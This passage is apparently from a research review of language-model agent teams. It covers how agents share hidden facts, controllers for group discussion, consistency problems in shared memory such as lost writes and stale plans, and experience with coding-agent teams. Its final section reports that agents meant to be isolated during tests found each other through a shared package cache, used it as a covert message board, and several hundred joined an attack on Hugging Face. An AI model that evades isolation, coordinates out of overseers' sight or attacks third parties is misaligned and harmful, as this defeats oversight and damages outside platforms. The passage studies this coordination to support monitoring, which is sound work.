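The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and measured the share of agents that chose the right option. When the facts were divided among a team's agents, this share averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best team, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while the same model with all the facts reached 98.1%. GPT-5-Nano's agents did no better after discussion than before it. Models that did better alone did not reliably do better in teams.

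On the three tasks they wrote themselves, Li and colleagues also tested 96 people in groups of four, who could chat for 15 minutes:

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed about half the gap between the first and last columns for people, but less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

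Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20, though the fall is small enough to be due to chance. Asking agents to be cooperative made little difference. Telling them that others might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

Larger groups mostly did worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven. The trend is rough, because groups of six did better than groups of five, and each size above four had only five tasks.

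Some groups agree too early, so Li and colleagues also tried telling one agent in four to be adversarial. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A designer would have to test this instruction separately for each model.

### Facts that nobody asks for

A team can fail because its agents do not state their facts, or because they do not make good use of the facts they hear. To separate the two, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks:

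| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have said in each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents can use the facts once someone states them. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others may know but have not yet said. In the stronger teams, an agent might say, "Your point about the dam is new to me," and ask for more. Agents in weaker teams agreed on East Town before the private facts came up.

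The structured protocol has two stages. In the first, which lasts two rounds, each agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason the leading option may be wrong. In the second, each agent summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Under this protocol, agents are never told that their information differs. A team can therefore do much better even if its agents don't reason well about each other's knowledge, as long as its rules require them to state facts and question early agreement.

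The failure to consider what others know may also be only part of the explanation. HiddenBench's standard prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which probably discouraged them from mentioning facts that seemed minor.

### A controller that decides who speaks next

Babu and colleagues go further than a fixed protocol. In their system, Consilience, every agent reports after each message how likely it thinks each option is. A controller then considers how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long the discussion has become, and whether the last message added a new fact or only repeated old ones. It also checks for growing confidence without new evidence. The simplest controller uses fixed rules to choose the next request:

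| Situation | Request | Agent that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The group is confident but recent evidence is weak | Challenge the leading answer | The one whose estimates differ most from the average |
| Agents disagree strongly | Explain the disagreement | The one whose estimates differ most from the average |
| Recent messages were repetitive or uninformative | State a new fact that matters for the decision | The one that has spoken least |
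| Anything else | State the facts that best separate the options | The one that has spoken least |

On HiddenBench, this controller averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. When each model used its best controller, 11 of the 12 did at least as well as when every agent had all the facts and voted without discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 43.1% taking turns, 95.4% with all the facts and 100% with the rule-based controller. Smaller models often overlook something when they get all the facts at once, so getting them in stages may help.

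Before committing to a request, Consilience tries out every available one and scores the discussion that would follow. Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions to calculate a margin for each round, so that the controller's choice will score within that margin of the best choice with at least a chosen probability. If a choice falls outside the margin, the system replaces it. The guarantee applies to the score in each round separately. It does not cover all the rounds of a discussion together or imply that the group will answer correctly. Without this step, the rule-based controller averaged 82% on the same models, so the step seems to add little accuracy.

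It is also unclear how much the controller's choices matter. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the request that prompts quiet agents to share facts (the last row of the table). None of their comparison conditions asked each agent for its facts on a fixed schedule, as Li and colleagues' protocol does. That protocol scored 73% to 80%, depending on the model, so a simple schedule might achieve much of the same gain.

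### Is talking worth the extra computation?

A team might do better than one agent simply because it uses more computing power. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, therefore compared groups to independent agents that used the same number of tokens. Their strictest comparison counted the independent agents as successful if at least one was right. When the facts were divided, groups whose members forwarded their private facts beat even this standard, by about a third with Qwen3.8-27B. No method of choosing among the independent answers could have done as well, so the gain must have come from the exchange of facts.

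When every agent had the same information, existing discussion methods did no better than a vote among independent agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, obtained a similar result with Claude Opus 4.6. They tested five ways of organizing agents on 100 prediction-market questions, with the same tools and no web search. No difference between any two designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

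He and colleagues also let agents organize themselves. Each agent could read only one message but could give this right to another agent. Identical agents formed hubs, in which one member collected enough rights to read many messages, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. Groups also improved by training on their own messages, without an answer key. These were mainly opening messages that shared all of the sender's private facts, which the ordinary HiddenBench teams had failed to do.

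### Facts buried in documents

HiddenBench gives each agent a short list of facts, and the newest models tested on it are from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on questions from legal, financial, medical and software material. For each question, they identified a set of facts that together were enough for the right decision, but not if any one was missing. In a payroll tax question, for example, one of these facts was a $5,012 payment to a worker called George.

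Dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving one model all the facts. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the source documents. The test included only questions that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts.

On two sets of legal questions, raising the limit on message length from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and a limit of 256 brought no further gain. This supports the suspicion that short messages contributed to the low scores on HiddenBench.

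Asking a member for information can also fail to bring out everything it knows. In some of Park and colleagues' teams, a coordinator chose who would speak and asked that member a question. If one member held nearly all the facts, a narrow question often brought out only some of them, which put coordinated teams further behind teams that took turns. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed this additional disadvantage. A coordinator that doesn't know what a member knows may do better with an open question.

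Sharing everything can hurt a team's performance. On tax questions, some team members had documents that contained none of the necessary facts, and their messages misled or distracted the model that made the final decision. Removing those messages raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%. Stating every fact works well on HiddenBench because each agent has only a few facts to share.

### Inferring what a group has agreed on

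When people share facts, an observer may want to know which ones the group has accepted. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, recorded groups of four people building a Lego structure. Three "directors" each had a picture of a different side of the target, and only the fourth person, the builder, could touch the blocks. The researchers transcribed what people said in ten sessions and annotated their gestures and the builder's actions.

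They then compared language models with a program based on dynamic epistemic logic. The program assumes that people believe what they see, and that their actions and statements reveal what they believe. If at least two people accept that a block is in a certain place, the program adds this to their common ground. The condition is weaker than common knowledge, because neither person has to know that the other accepts it.

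For the nine groups that succeeded, Zhu and colleagues measured how well each method's conclusions matched the structure the group built. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. At the end of a session, Qwen3-4B scored 0.67, Llama 3.2 3B 0.47 and the logic program 0.37. GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as a backup when it left out answers, scored 0.25. All the methods averaged below 0.15 when judged turn by turn.

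The models' lists of shared beliefs also had little in common with the program's. The program was often wrong about the structure, so this mismatch doesn't show that the models were wrong. For the tenth group, which failed after almost 54 minutes on the task, Qwen and GPT matched the program perfectly, because the members were so confused that there was hardly any common ground to find.

Agents in a team would also have to recognize when a fact has become common knowledge among themselves. Song, Hu and colleagues propose a test of this in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and have to unlock a door together. The test counts the colour as approximate common knowledge when three conditions hold:

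- The agents agree about the colour and about each other's beliefs.
- They have acknowledged this to each other, for example by writing "I know that you know".
- None of them has changed its beliefs about the colour for at least three turns.

Song and colleagues expect agents to do best if the prompt tells them to state what others believe and to acknowledge it, but they report no results yet. All the agents would read the same transcript. If that were common knowledge, a single message would work like a public announcement and the acknowledgements would be unnecessary. The test would therefore mainly show whether agents recognize what they can already infer from sharing a transcript.

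### Failures in recorded runs

In experiments like HiddenBench, researchers can trace a failure to missing communication because they decide what each agent knows. To measure how often such failures occur in ordinary agent systems, they need records of those systems at work. The best-known collection is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts failures in 1,642 execution traces (step-by-step records of runs) into 14 types. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the traces come from seven agent frameworks and that a language model labelled them.

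The 14 types form three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares in an earlier version, based on just over 200 traces:

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification, such as ignoring the task's requirements | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% |
| Verification, such as failing to check the result | 21.3% |

Inter-agent misalignment includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification, which also occur in hidden profile tasks. As *LumiMAS* (2025) explains, it also includes restarting a conversation, drifting from the task and acting against one's own reasoning. The category's share is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misjudge what others know.

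A label also doesn't show that the problem caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Needless repetition appeared in 71% of that model's failed runs, but also in 59% of its successful ones. Incorrect verification was more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

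MAST may also miss some failures that depend on private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents with separate principals and private states can fail in other ways, such as when nobody discovers that one of them has a needed capability.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined how many of the misalignment failures involve a mistake about another agent. They looked for traces in which one agent acted without considering what another knew, believed or intended, and in which a better action was clear. In one example, a supervisor agent kept sending account passwords to an agent that needed a Spotify access token. They turned each suitable trace into a question about what the other agent knew and what the first should have done.

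Ishfaq and Melo also tried training a small model on these questions, but the learning rate was so low that the model hardly changed. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether such training works.

Only 39 of the 242 traces they classified were suitable, and 36 of those came from a single framework, MetaGPT. They had already excluded another 258 traces, which came from a framework whose second "agent" only executed code. In many of the unsuitable traces, agents repeated their prompts, got stuck in loops of questions and answers, or received conflicting settings from the framework. Better reasoning about what teammates know would probably not have prevented those failures.

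## Language-model agents writing to a shared memory

Agents can write what they find to a shared memory, such as a file, a database or a code repository, instead of asking each other for facts. In theory, this could completely solve the problem of hidden facts. As Halpern and Moses remark, when processors' knowledge depends only on the contents of a common memory, even their distributed knowledge is common knowledge.

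Language-model agents do not meet this condition, because a model works from its context rather than directly from the shared memory. The context is the text the model receives before each output, including copies of whatever the agent read earlier. This is the agent's local state, and it can differ between two agents that read the same file at different times. Even an agent that has just read the latest version may take a minute to generate its next action. The file may change in that time, so the agent knows what the file contained when it read it but only believes that the contents are still the same.

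### How an edit disappears

Suppose coding agents A and B share a settings file. A has to raise the timeout from 30 to 60, and B has to raise the number of retries from 3 to 5. Each reads the file, edits its own copy and writes the whole file back:

| Time | Event | File afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A reads the file | Version 7: timeout 30, retries 3 |
| 12:00:10 | B reads the file | Version 7: timeout 30, retries 3 |
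| 12:00:40 | A writes its copy | Version 8: timeout 60, retries 3 |
| 12:01:00 | B writes its copy | Version 9: timeout 30, retries 5 |

A's edit is gone, and neither agent gets an error message. This lost write can cause other failures. A now has a stale belief that the timeout is 60. If A records this in the team's notes, the notes contradict the file, and another agent may base a plan on the notes. If two more agents copy the claim into their own reports, a reader may think that three agents have checked it.

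Version control software, which developers use to track changes to code, could merge these two edits if they are far enough apart in the file. But it misses some conflicts. If A renames a function while B adds a call to the old name in another file, the software will merge both changes even though the resulting program fails.

### How often agents act on outdated copies

*S-Bus* (Khan, May 2026) reported that when four agents wrote to the same entry at the same time and the store kept only the last write, edits disappeared silently in 20 of 20 trials. The paper describes this test in one sentence, and the section it cites for details covers a different experiment. The result is also close to inevitable, because when four agents start from the same version and each replaces the whole entry, only one agent's contribution can survive.

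It is harder to tell how often this happens in ordinary use. Khan says the MAST study of recorded failures found that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. But that study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examined seven frameworks, and LangGraph was not one of them, so the figure should not count as evidence. Khan writes instead in a later paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), that such failures are largely absent from existing taxonomies because current benchmarks rarely have agents compete for shared state. The same paper reproduces a silent lost write in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, so the problem does occur in real software.

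Khan's best-documented experiment concerns outdated reads. Four GPT-4o-mini agents designed a data pipeline, with one agent each for ingestion, transformation, storage and monitoring. Each agent wrote only its own part but read all four. In 40 runs without checks, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from an agent that had read an outdated version of another part.

The rate is so high because all four agents kept writing at the same time. Khan did not measure whether the designs suffered. In a separate test with 600 trials, each agent also had its own part to write, and a language model judged every result coherent, whether or not the agents had up-to-date information. An outdated copy does harm only if the part that changed matters to the agent's task.

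### Locks and ordering guarantees

A lock would have saved A's edit. A reserves the file before reading it and releases it after writing, so B waits and then reads version 8. But the lock lasts as long as the model takes to generate its edit. When Khan had 16 agents take turns, they needed 99 seconds for work that took 5.5 seconds in parallel. In the later paper, Khan found that locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

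Processor designers faced a similar problem when several processors began to share one memory. They developed consistency models, which specify when and in what order one processor's writes become visible to the others. Suppose A saves new test results and then sets a flag to "finished". Some hardware lets B see the flag before the results. Under sequential consistency, a strict guarantee, all processors see all writes in a single order that respects the order in which each processor made them, so if B sees the flag, it can also see the results.

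Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, argue that agents need guarantees of this kind and rules for what a reader should do about conflicting entries. They wrote in March 2026 that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. They propose no specific guarantee, so there is no overhead to report.

Sequential consistency alone would not have saved A's edit. Both agents read the latest version available, and both would agree that version 9 came after version 8. The guarantee covers single reads and writes, while the error arose between B's read and B's write. In June 2026, Khan therefore defined a series of levels that treat reading, generating and writing as one operation. Each level rules out one more failure than the level before:

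| Level | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 | An agent writes a result based on a value that changed while the model was generating |
| 2 | An agent builds on another agent's output, which the other agent then withdraws |
| 3 | External effects, such as emails, happen in a different order from the writes behind them |
| 4 | An agent's plan relies on a tool that is no longer available |

A proof checker confirmed that software at each level prevents the failures it should. The proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but language models in ordinary use don't always do this.

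### Checking what an agent read before it wrote

S-Bus lets agents work without locks, using an approach that database engineers call optimistic concurrency control. Its server records which version of each entry an agent has fetched, and rejects the agent's write if any of those entries has since changed. In the example, the server would reject B's write because B had read version 7, which was out of date. B would then read version 8, redo its edit and save a file with both changes.

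The check covers everything the agent has read, not just the entry it is writing. In an example from Khan, two agents read a description of a database that uses PostgreSQL. A third agent switches the database to SQLite, and the first two then write a migration script and tests for the wrong system. No other agent has changed the script or the tests, so checking only those files would miss the problem. S-Bus rejects both writes because the description has changed.

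With this check on, none of the 638 writes in the pipeline experiment relied on an outdated version in the server's records. The server rejected 14 to 16 writes per run, and agents had to redo them. Repeated work becomes a serious problem when many agents write to one entry. With 16 agents, the server rejected about 86% of attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent has only a 54% chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.856⁵) and needs about 20 attempts for a 95% chance.

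The check can also replace lost revisions with contradictory ones. Khan had four agents revise a single shared entry, such as an investment portfolio. With the check on, more of the agents' revisions survived, but they contradicted each other, for instance by setting the share of equities first to 65% and then to 60%. A language model judged all 90 final entries contradictory, compared with 77 of 90 when later writes erased earlier ones. Khan recommends having agents take turns on this kind of task and using S-Bus when each agent has its own entry to write.

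Up-to-date information did not always help either. In another test with one shared entry, the judge found errors in 41% of results when all agents had current information and 29% when one agent worked from an old copy. Khan's explanation is that agents who all saw the current state proposed redundant fixes to the same step, while the agent with the old copy worked on something else.

### Repairing the copy in an agent's context

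A check on writes does not help an agent that only answers a question, because it writes nothing. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a customer asks about an order of 60, the agent says the order does not qualify.

The Concord system updates the context itself. It links each passage an agent has read to the source version and lines it came from. When the source changes, Concord finds every passage in any agent's context that depends on the changed lines. If the edit is small, it corrects the passage in place. Otherwise it removes the passage and tells the agent to read the source again.

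To test this, Liu and colleagues turned 40 questions from an existing benchmark into folders of documents, each containing at least one false fact. As soon as the agent had read a false fact, the test software restored the true one. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model then answered correctly:

| What the agent gets | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
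| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool that shows the change, which it has to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A notice alone helped surprisingly little. Agents told that a file had changed often did not reread it or did not revise their answers. The tool that showed the change helped more but used 60–83% more tokens than giving the agents no help. Concord used 5–15% fewer tokens than no help, so in this test the repair saved more tokens than it used.

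In a real system, most of the overhead comes from detecting changes. The test software made every change through a channel that Concord monitored. If any program on a computer can edit the files, Concord has to watch the file system, and for a remote database it may have to check repeatedly for changes. Concord also repairs only what an agent has read, not the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

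### Transactions for beliefs

In a database, a transaction groups several operations so that others do not see a half-finished result. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) applies this idea to beliefs. It separates recording an observation from committing to it as a belief that other agents may act on.

Suppose a customer-support agent looks up order 841 and records that the customer can have a refund. The record starts as tentative, and other agents normally do not see it. To commit it, the agent has to pass four checks:

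1. The agent is at least 60% confident, or the source is highly trusted.
2. The record's period of validity includes the present.
3. The record does not lose to a conflicting one. If another agent has committed a different answer since this transaction began, MemTX rejects the late record, however trusted its source. Otherwise the more trusted source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
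4. Nothing the record depends on is about to be withdrawn.

MemTX blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while a relevant transaction is unfinished. If a belief later turns out to be wrong, MemTX follows links to everything agents derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and records that someone should undo any reversible action. If a refund has already gone out, MemTX can only flag the payment.

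Li and colleagues built 90 test cases to compare MemTX with eight other methods on five models. MemTX did best on four models and tied with the best alternative on the fifth, GPT-5.5. It was the only method with which no model took a harmful action. The cases cover the six kinds of failure that MemTX is meant to prevent, so they do not show how much it would help in everyday use.

MemTX's protection adds checks and delays. An agent has to commit its plan before acting on it, and another agent's unfinished draft can delay an action. The protection is also incomplete. In its strictest mode, MemTX requires the store to contain at least one belief that has passed every check, but this need not be the belief the action is based on. The tests with language models used a weaker mode without this requirement.

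### Deciding between contradictory entries

A store that keeps the latest write resolves every contradiction, but often wrongly. A language model could act as judge, though it may give a different verdict when the same claims appear in a different order. In November 2026, Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposed a fixed formula instead. Each claim gets a score between 0 and 1:

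score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

Recency starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. Evidence is 0.9 for a database record, 0.85 for a tool's output and 0.3 for an agent's bare assertion. Trust is the agent's past accuracy in that subject, starting at 0.5. The claim with the higher score wins. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the store keeps both claims and the older one stays in use.

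Suppose a day-old database record gives a customer's address, and an agent now asserts a different one without evidence. With average trust for both, the record scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.63 and the assertion scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.6. The difference is too small to choose between them, so the store keeps both. If a tool's output supported the new address, the agent's claim would score 0.78 and replace the record.

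The cost is that many conflicts stay unresolved. Jlassi and colleagues compared the formula with keeping the latest write:

| | Synthetic test, latest write | Synthetic test, formula | Web questions, latest write | Web questions, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts decided | 96.6% | 57.7% | 89.5% | 20.6% |
| Correct when decided | 58.8% | 69.2% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| Wrong choices although the right answer was available | 777 | 254 | 54 | 4 |

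On the synthetic test, the formula left so many cases undecided that it gave the right answer in only 40% of all cases, compared with 57% for keeping the latest write. It is therefore a good choice only where a wrong entry does much more damage than an unresolved one. On the web questions, the gain in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

The formula also partly prevents a claim from gaining credit through repetition. It ignores an agent's stated confidence and scores only the single best piece of evidence, so ten agents that repeat a rumour score no higher on evidence than one. The robots that counted one measurement twice had the same problem. But repeating a claim still makes it count as recent, which can raise its score. After three days, the database record's score falls to 0.51, so an agent can replace it by repeating the old rumour, which then scores 0.6. A designer could prevent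 this by giving a repeated claim the date of its original evidence.

### What a belief rests on

An agent can have the latest version of every entry in shared memory and still act on an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that reads an order and stores a plan to ship it. The customer then cancels. A second agent fetches the latest versions of the order and the plan, and ships the goods even though the order is marked as cancelled. The plan is the latest one stored, but it was based on the order as it stood before the cancellation.

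PlanFence stores the exact versions of the facts each plan is based on. Before an important action, it requests the current version of each fact from the agent responsible for it. If any fact has changed, the planning agent may make one new plan. If that plan also fails the check, PlanFence blocks the action.

S-Bus could not catch these cases by itself, because it records what the acting agent has read, and only the planner had read the old order. Its check detected none of the conflicts in 30 such handoffs, but it detected all 30 when Chen and colleagues gave it the versions the plan was based on. They also ran 30 live tasks with five agents and changed a requirement after the planning stage. Agents that only checked whether their information was current followed the outdated plan every time, while those with PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly.

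The check delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds on a simulated mobile network. The alternative, announcing every change to every other agent, takes 16 messages with five agents and four changes between actions. PlanFence instead sends one query for each fact that matters. Announcements took fewer messages only when changes were rare.

The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 stores each belief with its justifications. When a belief loses its last valid justification, the system retracts it and rechecks whatever depended on it. For example, "ship order 841" might rest on "the customer has paid" and "there is no cancellation". When a cancellation arrives, the system retracts the plan to ship without anyone having to search for it.

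Researchers extended these systems to several agents around 1990. David Bridgeland and Michael Huhns required each agent's beliefs to be consistent, but required agents to agree only about the facts they shared. Cindy Mason and Rowland Johnson let agents hold contradictory conclusions as long as each conclusion followed from assumptions that the agent had recorded. If one agent concludes that a server has failed and another concludes that the network has, the team may do better to keep both conclusions, with the reasons for them, until someone runs a test. A shared memory that stores only one value per entry would lose one of the conclusions.

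Truth maintenance requires storage and computation, and in systems that track every combination of assumptions, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Language models add another difficulty because they do not reliably report their reasons. When Khan asked agents to list the entries they had used, a human annotator found that they had needed only about half of them. PlanFence avoids this problem by having the application record everything that went into the model's context. The check then covers the whole context, but irrelevant changes may trigger new plans.

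Few developers of agent memory have worked on such repairs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or withdrawing it.

### What developers of coding teams report

Large teams of coding agents have run into many of the same problems. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described its experience in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Its agents first claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read freely and made a write fail if the file had changed since the agent read it, much as S-Bus does. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

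Cursor had more success with separate roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, workers each complete a task without coordinating with each other, and a judge decides whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that integrated the workers' output, but removed it because it became a bottleneck and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a simpler arrangement without a planner. Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler of about 100,000 lines. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second one choose another task. Their edits often conflicted, but the agents could usually merge them.

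This worked as long as there were many separate tasks. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only some files with the new one, so different agents found different bugs. Neither company ran a controlled comparison, but in both accounts, dividing the work well mattered at least as much as controlling access to the files.

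### Coordination between agents that do not know of each other

A shared memory can also connect agents that nobody intended to connect. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated during OpenAI tests discovered each other through a shared cache of software packages and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR summarized in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026).

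Abrahamsson and colleagues studied coordination through a shared memory in a small experiment. A second researcher rebuilt it from a written description without seeing the original software or results. Four agents each get an arithmetic task and access to the memory. The prompt presents the memory as a place for their own intermediate results, and nothing mentions other agents. Two of the tasks are halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by C_A, a number it did not have. Another had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A and multiply it by the first agent's sum.

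Both agents looked at the store and found it empty. Each then saved its own sum, 34 or 39, under the name used in its task. When they looked again, each found an entry with the name of the missing number, read it and submitted the correct answer, 1,326. They needed no beliefs about each other, since each could treat the number as something in its workspace.

When two GPT-6 Astra agents shared a store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store, they never both did. The prompt included the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Models from three companies differed in whether they saved intermediate results, but when another agent's entry was visible, they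 read it in 493 of 501 runs. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that developers treat any shared store as a communication channel, give agents separate areas within it and log its use.

The run with the two digit sums also contained a lost write. The other two agents had unrelated tasks, but both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second agent's 77 replaced the first agent's 52. When the first agent read the entry back, it noted that the 77 was wrong and submitted 52. It could not tell that another agent had written the 77, because the store did not show who had written each entry.
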